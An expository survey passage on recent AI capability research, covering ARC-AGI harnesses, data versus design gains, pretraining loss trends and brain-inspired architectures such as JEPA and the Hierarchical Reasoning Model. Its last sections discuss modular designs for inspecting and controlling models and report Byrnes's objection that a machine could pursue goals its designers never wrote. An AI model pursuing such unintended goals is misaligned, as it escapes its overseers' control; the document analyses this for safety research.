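In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) gave 400 public puzzles to one model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its trained reasoning mode switched off. They then built increasingly elaborate harnesses around it. In the main one, five copies of the model study the examples separately and describe the patterns. Five more copies read the descriptions and write programs, and the harness runs each program on the examples to see which work. In the most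 elaborate version, a copy whose program keeps failing can also trigger a new analysis of the puzzle.

| Setup | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, one try | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, one try | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Separate explorers and programmers, two tries | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with fresh exploration on request, two tries | 67.25% | $0.62 |

Some parts of the system affected the score far more than others. In the 57.5% version, a program that worked on at least half of the examples went back to its author for one revision. Removing this step lowered the score by only 0.75 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Removing a scratchpad where the programmers could think before acting lowered it by 5.75 points. Fresh exploration added 9.75 points, because a programmer with the wrong idea about a puzzle gains little from refining that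 idea. A designer could easily have guessed that revision was essential and the scratchpad was a minor detail.

The gain of about 52 points can't be credited to design alone. The best harness spent about 310 times as much per puzzle as the bare model, and Moghe and Chin didn't test the bare model with hundreds of tries and the same way of choosing among them. Much of the benefit came from running more explorers. The simpler harness never passed 45.5% with one explorer but reached 52.75% with two. The model's trained reasoning was also switched off, so the hand-built harness may have been doing what reinforcement learning would otherwise have taught the model to do.

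Some evidence suggests that newer models have built-in abilities that earlier models got from harnesses. In late 2025 the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% with a loop that proposes, checks and improves solutions. The loop also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests, expected such improvements to be built into commercial systems. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle. But Google hasn't fully explained how Deep Think works, and it may contain its own harness.

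### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has stayed difficult because its makers replace it with a new version when models catch up. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) collects the following results up to February 2026.

| Version | Task | Best AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule for a grid | 96% | 77% for an average online worker |
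| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combine several rules, some of which depend on context | 84.6% | 60% for an average test-taker |
| ARC-AGI-3 preview (2025) | Work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it | 12.58% | Over 1,200 players finished most of the games they started |

Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI stayed below 20% until 2024, while developers mainly scaled up pretraining. They rose quickly once models reasoned at length before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored high at about $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle. Scores fall from one version of the test to the next, and Vahdati and colleagues conclude that all current approaches share a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Their conclusion fits the small systems in their survey, which lost more than half their score, but it poorly fits the best model, which fell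 only from 96% to 84.6% and did better than the average person on ARC-AGI-2.

Training on similar puzzles may explain part of this success. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours ARC uses, such as green for 3, when the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Its training data evidently included many such puzzles. The model still had to solve new ones, but the test was measuring less of what Chollet designed it to measure.

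The third version tests exploration, which GPT-3 also handled poorly in Binz and Schulz's experiments. Its score rewards systems for using few actions, so it isn't a percentage of games solved. A small convolutional network that learned as it played won the preview. These results all predate the much stronger models released in the second half of 2026, so they can't show what current language models are unable to do.

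### Dividing the credit

Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and design in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the best public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the best public text collection from each year. A recipe includes the network's layout and the training method. They trained a small model on each combination and gave it ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they make training about 44 times as efficient.

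Training the largest of these models took 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's total, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for big models. A small network has limited capacity, so careful selection of text helps it more than it helps a large one. They also think that efficiency is the wrong measure of design. Large training runs used to break down because numbers overflowed or chips ran out of memory, and much of the work on network design went into making bigger runs possible.

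Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the value of a design can depend on scale. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements one by one from small models, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with computing power. Including that switch, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google had compared ten network designs and found that the best one at a small size was often not the best at a larger size. These results are awkward for both camps, because one design choice contributed more than nearly everything else, yet small experiments could not have shown how much, and the transformer is a general-purpose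 network with no parts modelled on mental faculties.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines progress outside pretraining in 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters can be downloaded, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used each model's pretraining loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. That half includes gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which use more computing power as well as new ideas. The share may be different for the leading closed models.

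One pair of closed models points the same way. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the same index. A gain of 22 points normally takes more than a year at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that reinforcement learning, reasoning in writing and heavier use of computing power while answering all arrived within a few months, so it is hard to credit any one of them. One of Epoch's four measures, which gives models five attempts to write working code without tools, showed no acceleration. Developers hadn't concentrated on that setting in training.

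### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper makes the strongest form of the case for scale. It argues that modern AI looks like a collection of special techniques, but that these are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

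OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token thus rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. These figures can't be compared with GPT-3's because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

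Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. The scaling laws implied that the decline would slow.

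The record supports Pachocki less for the earlier years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

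The sudden fall in 2026 has several possible explanations. Newer models may have trained on more code, which would help them on a test made of code, although Ivanov got similar results with web text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. These explanations don't show whether scale or design caused the fall, because a larger model, better data and a better network can all lower the loss. Raschka would like to see the same graph with computing power in place of dates, which would at least show how much of the fall came from OpenAI's bigger training runs.

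### What the systems of 2026 can do

GPT-3 got about a tenth of five-digit additions right. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and that a computer checked the proof.

In software, agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons doubled roughly every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, or grew about tenfold a year. The developer Simon Willison described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as the point at which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". Passing tests is still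 easier than writing code that people want to keep. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

These results settle some of the predictions made around the time of GPT-3. Goertzel's statement that no system had achieved abstract reasoning without built-in symbols no longer holds, if proving a conjecture that had been open since 1991 counts as abstract reasoning. About half of the language researchers in the 2022 survey expected that some important problems in their field would need strong biases designed by experts. Systems with no modules for grammar or meaning have since solved most of those problems. Brown and colleagues were right about what to add to GPT-3. Their expectation that prediction alone would reach a limit is harder to judge, because developers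 made the additions before anyone found a limit, and the loss is still falling.

LeCun's prediction that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level intelligence is only partly settled. Reinforcement learning is a different way of training from pretraining on text, and without it language models' results would probably be much less impressive. But it starts from the same kind of pretrained transformer that LeCun doubted.

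### Letting AI search for better designs

People will have to choose between designing a system by hand and scaling up the one they have unless AI can search for designs. This search is the outer loop that Clune wanted to automate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each change automatically and builds on the best. It made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. The saving was useful, but AlphaEvolve didn't change how the network was organised.

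In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small model of GPT-2's type to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. They have reduced the time from 45 minutes to under three, and AI agents now also contribute improvements. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of METR's study of the contest, lists reasons for caution. An agent may have read about its "discovery" in training, the public record leaves out failed attempts, and what works for a model with 124 million parameters may not work for frontier models. Gundlach's results make the last reason especially serious, because a search among small models could have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

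The search may do better with data than with network designs. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that automated researchers could find improvements in training text like those of the past by trial and error, changing the mixture, training a model and measuring the result. OpenAI goes further in its November post, saying that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

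People disagree about whether AI has already sped up its own development. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the improvement of OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. On this account, each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

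## Brain-inspired designs tested against plain networks, 2022 to 2026

Most parts that developers added to language models after GPT-3 came from engineering rather than neuroscience. Other researchers still base their designs on the brain, and some recent designs are specific enough to test. A good score doesn't show that the brain-like part produced it, so the most useful experiments compare performance with and without that part.

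### LeCun's blueprint

In June 2022 Yann LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a design for a whole mind with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what different actions would lead to. A cost module measures how bad each outcome would be, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task. LeCun loosely matches the modules to brain regions, for example the memory to the hippocampus and the configurator to parts of the prefrontal cortex.

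Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. The actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts where the cup will end up, and the cost module scores the result. If the cup would land on the floor, the cost is high. The system can calculate how to adjust each movement to lower the cost, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. After several rounds of adjustment, the robot makes the first movement, looks again and makes a new plan.

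In LeCun's 2022 design, people write the part of the cost module that plays the role of pain and hunger. Another part learns to predict future costs, and most of the other modules also learn. LeCun therefore designs the division of labour but leaves nearly all the knowledge to training, which is consistent with his view in the 2017 debate that the mind needs little innate knowledge. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into steps.

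### Predicting representations

LeCun's method for training the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, which is impossible and mostly useless. A JEPA predicts a representation of the frame instead. An encoder, f, turns the current frame x and the later frame y into lists of numbers, and a predictor, g, guesses the second list from the first. Training reduces

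‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖² + Ω

The encoder can lower the first term by leaving out whatever it can't predict, such as the leaves. But it could also make the term zero by giving every frame the same list. Ω penalises that, for instance by requiring each number in the list to vary from frame to frame.

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) follows the method from a 2023 version for pictures to versions for video. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The system could then plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen in training. This tests the part of LeCun's blueprint in which a system predicts the results of actions and picks the best ones. V-JEPA 2 has no configurator, and it scores actions only by the distance between the predicted representation and that of a picture of the goal.

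LeCun has since left Meta after 12 years. His new company, AMI, raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round to build world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). One reason for this approach is LeCun's argument that text contains too little data.

### A small encoder and a model 660 times larger

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who both work at AMI, published a study that the French press took as possible proof that size doesn't make a language model good. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, wrote that the study claims a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than one 660 times larger, but the study measures something narrower than that.

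Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested how closely text models agree with an image model, DINOv2, about which things are alike. Using 1,024 captioned pictures, they measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that match between the two models. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, used the same measure. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

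| Text model | Parameters | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on texts about the same picture | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Same encoder, trained to predict the next token | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Same encoder, trained on two damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The small encoder agreed with DINOv2 on about 1.8 of the ten neighbours, while Qwen agreed with DINOv2 on about 1.5. The encoder is an ordinary BERT-type transformer, trained on texts from 940 million web images to give similar representations to different texts about the same picture. Next-token prediction instead relates the start of a document to its continuation, which shares the writer's style as well as the subject. In an experiment with several captions per photograph, the scene accounted for 0.80 of the encoder's representation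 on Balestriero and LeCun's measure, compared with 0.61 after next-token training. The rest depended on the wording of the particular caption.

They also prove that, in an idealised world, separate JEPAs for pictures and text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same situations and each problem has only one best solution. Real pictures and captions don't meet these conditions exactly, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

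The 660-fold difference shows that a good choice of training pairs can outweigh size on this measure. The study didn't test whether the encoder knows more or reasons better than Qwen, and the encoder can't write a sentence. The encoder also had indirect help from vision, because an image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each picture. In smaller runs, replacing its captions with a paraphrase of the original text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun also tuned the settings only for their own method, and one of their four large training runs scored just 0.121, although the average of the four was above Qwen's score.

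The comparison between 0.184 and 0.111 is more informative, because the network, the texts and the amount of training were the same. It supports LeCun's complaint that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn representations that match vision. It does not support the six-module blueprint, because this encoder has none of those modules. Scale also helped, as a smaller encoder improved from 0.034 to 0.125 when Balestriero and LeCun replaced a small set of captions with the texts of 50 million web images.

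### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) allows a more direct test, because its designers credited its success to a particular feature of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex tend to combine information over longer periods than lower ones, which respond quickly to detail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, gave their network a slow module for planning and a fast one for detailed work. Each is a small transformer that repeatedly updates its own state, a set of numbers it carries forward:

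fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), after every T steps

With T = 2 and two rounds, the update order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. The network reads its answer from the slow state. It can run this sequence up to 16 times, each time starting from the states the previous pass reached, and in training it gets a correction after every pass. Each module has four layers, so 16 passes of six updates apply 384 layers in total, reusing the network's eight layers.

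HRM has 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize quotes 41%), compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. After training on 1,000 extremely hard Sudokus, HRM also solved 55% of those it was tested on, while the language models Wang and colleagues tested solved none.

They also looked for brain-like organisation, using a measure of how many independent directions a module's activity varies in:

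PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. The PR is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and 1 if it is all in one direction. On Sudoku, the slow module had a PR of about 90 and the fast one about 30. The ratio of 3 is fairly close to the 2.25 that Wang and colleagues give for higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. Both modules had a PR of about 41 before training, so the model learned the difference, although people had designed the two modules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational and doesn't show that the difference helps the model solve puzzles.

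The HRM paper's evidence that the design improved the score was also weak. A plain transformer of the same size scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, about half HRM's score. But HRM differed from the transformer both in having two modules and in being able to repeat its computation, so the comparison couldn't show how much each difference contributed.

### ARC Prize takes it apart

In August 2025 ARC Prize tested HRM on its hidden puzzles. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* also reports what happened when researchers changed one part at a time.

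The brain-inspired hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contributed little to its score. Replacing both modules with a plain transformer of the same size, and keeping everything else, gave a score within about five points of HRM's. Nobody had tuned the transformer, and HRM used more computation, so the hierarchy may not explain even that gap.

Repeating the whole sequence, which ARC Prize calls the outer loop, contributed much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

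The outer loop could also be called brain-inspired, since Wang and colleagues compare its repeated corrections to rhythms that control when the brain learns. But engineers already had the idea. The Universal Transformer, which researchers at Google and the University of Amsterdam published in 2018, runs the same layers repeatedly and has a similar rule for when to stop.

ARC Prize also found that HRM trains in advance on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle, together with an identification code for the puzzle. In the test it receives the code and a new grid, but not the examples. Training on the 400 test puzzles' examples alone gave a score of 31%, so the other 560 puzzles in the original training set added only about 10 points. The training didn't include the answers HRM had to give. But its score and o3-mini's measure different abilities, because HRM can't attempt a puzzle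 that was missing from its training, whereas o3-mini first receives the examples in its prompt.

### Simpler networks do better

In October 2025, Ge, Liao and Poggio, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. This version did as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

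The same month, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and dropped the biological explanation. On this account the slow state is just the current answer and the fast state is the rough work behind it. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, and took first place in the contest's paper award, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Jolicoeur-Martineau measured the effect of each design choice on the hard Sudokus, using a version with 5 million parameters:

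| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the answer and the rough work | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5% |

HRM's memory-saving shortcut made the largest difference. HRM computes corrections for only the last update of each module, which Wang and colleagues defend partly as closer to how a brain could learn. Using the same shortcut in TRM lowered its score by 31 points, so at least one choice with a biological rationale seems to have hurt HRM's performance. But keeping two states did help, which counts against concluding from ARC Prize's results that dividing up the work is useless.

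Two analyses from December 2025 examined where the scores came from. In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a plain 32-layer transformer with one that runs four layers eight times. Both perform 32 layers of computation, but the looped network has an eighth of the parameters. It scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, while the plain one scored 23.75%. Repetition therefore helps in itself, not only by adding computation. With two further changes, neither copied from the brain, they reached 53.8%.

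*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied a published copy of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which normally answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for example with the colours swapped, and takes a vote. Without the vote, its score fell from 40% to 29.25%. With the wrong identification code for the puzzle, its score fell to zero. The first of its repeated steps gave 94% of the final accuracy, so this copy of TRM does little extended reasoning on ARC puzzles.

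The hierarchy's best remaining defence comes from a study that removes the modules but keeps the different speeds. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use one network and one state, s, and update each number in the state by

s ← (1 − a)s + a × (new output)

A number with a = 1 changes completely at every step. One with a = 1/49 keeps more than half of its old value after 30 steps. The network reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers. The model finished training with 55% of the Sudokus right when every number changed at full speed, 81.9% when all the numbers shared one medium speed, and 91.2% when they had a range of speeds. The version with a range of speeds reached 92.1% at its best point in training, compared with 88.3% for a TRM with the same data, parameters and computation.

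A range of speeds, one of the features Wang and colleagues took from the brain, therefore added nine points on this task. Glass and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced memorisation rather than planning. A network can easily memorise so few training puzzles, and making it pass its answer through slowly changing numbers discourages this. If they are right, the benefit could shrink when there is plenty of data, as the benefit of convolution did.

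### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers can credit a result to a brain-like part only if they compare the system with a plain network that has the same size, training data and computing power, and change one thing at a time. Early publicity for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) compared it with language models that were far larger and had not been trained on the examples from the test puzzles. When ARC Prize compared HRM with a plain network of the same size trained on the same data, most of the hierarchy's apparent benefit disappeared. Gao and colleagues found that looping still helped after they matched the amount of computation.

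Tuning also affects these comparisons, because people usually tune their own design more carefully than its rival. Glass and colleagues tuned TRM as well, which slightly raised its best score. If they hadn't, some of their improvement could have come from better settings.

These networks are thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, and they only solve puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks was hard to see at small sizes, so a brain-like part that adds nothing at 27 million parameters might still help at a much larger size. A part that helps a small network might also become unnecessary in a larger one. Large language models had reached 96% on ARC-AGI-1 by early 2026, so HRM and TRM are interesting mainly for how much they do with so few parameters.

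### Modules for inspection and control

Brain-like parts may be worth having even if they don't raise scores. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (ICLR 2026), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues divided each layer of a pretrained language model into four experts, named after the functions of human brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained the experts on a small set of examples sorted by the kind of thinking required, rather than letting the experts' roles form by themselves. They then trained the router, and finally the whole model on a much larger set.

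The experts mostly kept the specialties they were assigned. Removing the logic expert, for instance, made the model much worse at mathematics. Users could also steer the model by sending more of the text to the social expert and less to the logic expert. The model matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests, so the imposed division didn't reduce its ability at the small sizes tested. Language models develop a similar division among their neurons without being designed to, but those neurons are scattered through the layers. The designed model groups each kind of work in a separate expert that people can find and switch off.

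Topoformer, which Taha Binhuraib, Greta Tuckute and Nicholas Blauch presented in 2024, copies the spatial organisation of the cortex, where neighbouring patches often respond to similar things. The units in a standard transformer have no meaningful order. Topoformer arranges the units in its attention layers on a grid and limits many of their connections to nearby units. After training, units with similar responses lie close together, so researchers can map the network's organisation. A BERT-type version did about as well on language tests as an ordinary control model, and its map partly matched the layout of responses in the human language network.

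These results support a safety argument for modular systems. If a system keeps its goals, predictions and plans in known places, people could read the plan before the system acts, or remove a dangerous ability without damaging the rest. LeCun makes a related argument for his blueprint, in which people write a part of the cost function that the system can't change by learning. This is meant to stop its behaviour from drifting.

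Byrnes, whose own account of the brain also has a learning part steered by a fixed one, objected in 2023 that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a cost that would reliably make a machine care about people. The system would also plan using the learned part of the cost module, which only predicts the fixed part's output and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A machine could therefore pursue something its designers never wrote down, even though they know which module contains its goals.

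A module's contents may also not match its name. Further training can put social knowledge into a logic expert if that lowers the loss, and removing an expert reveals only the functions that people test for. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues tried to enforce the separation during training. They let chosen kinds of text, such as passages about viruses, change only one part of a language model, and then deleted that part. The model became much worse at predicting such text. This kind of module has an obvious safety use, and its design is not based on the brain.
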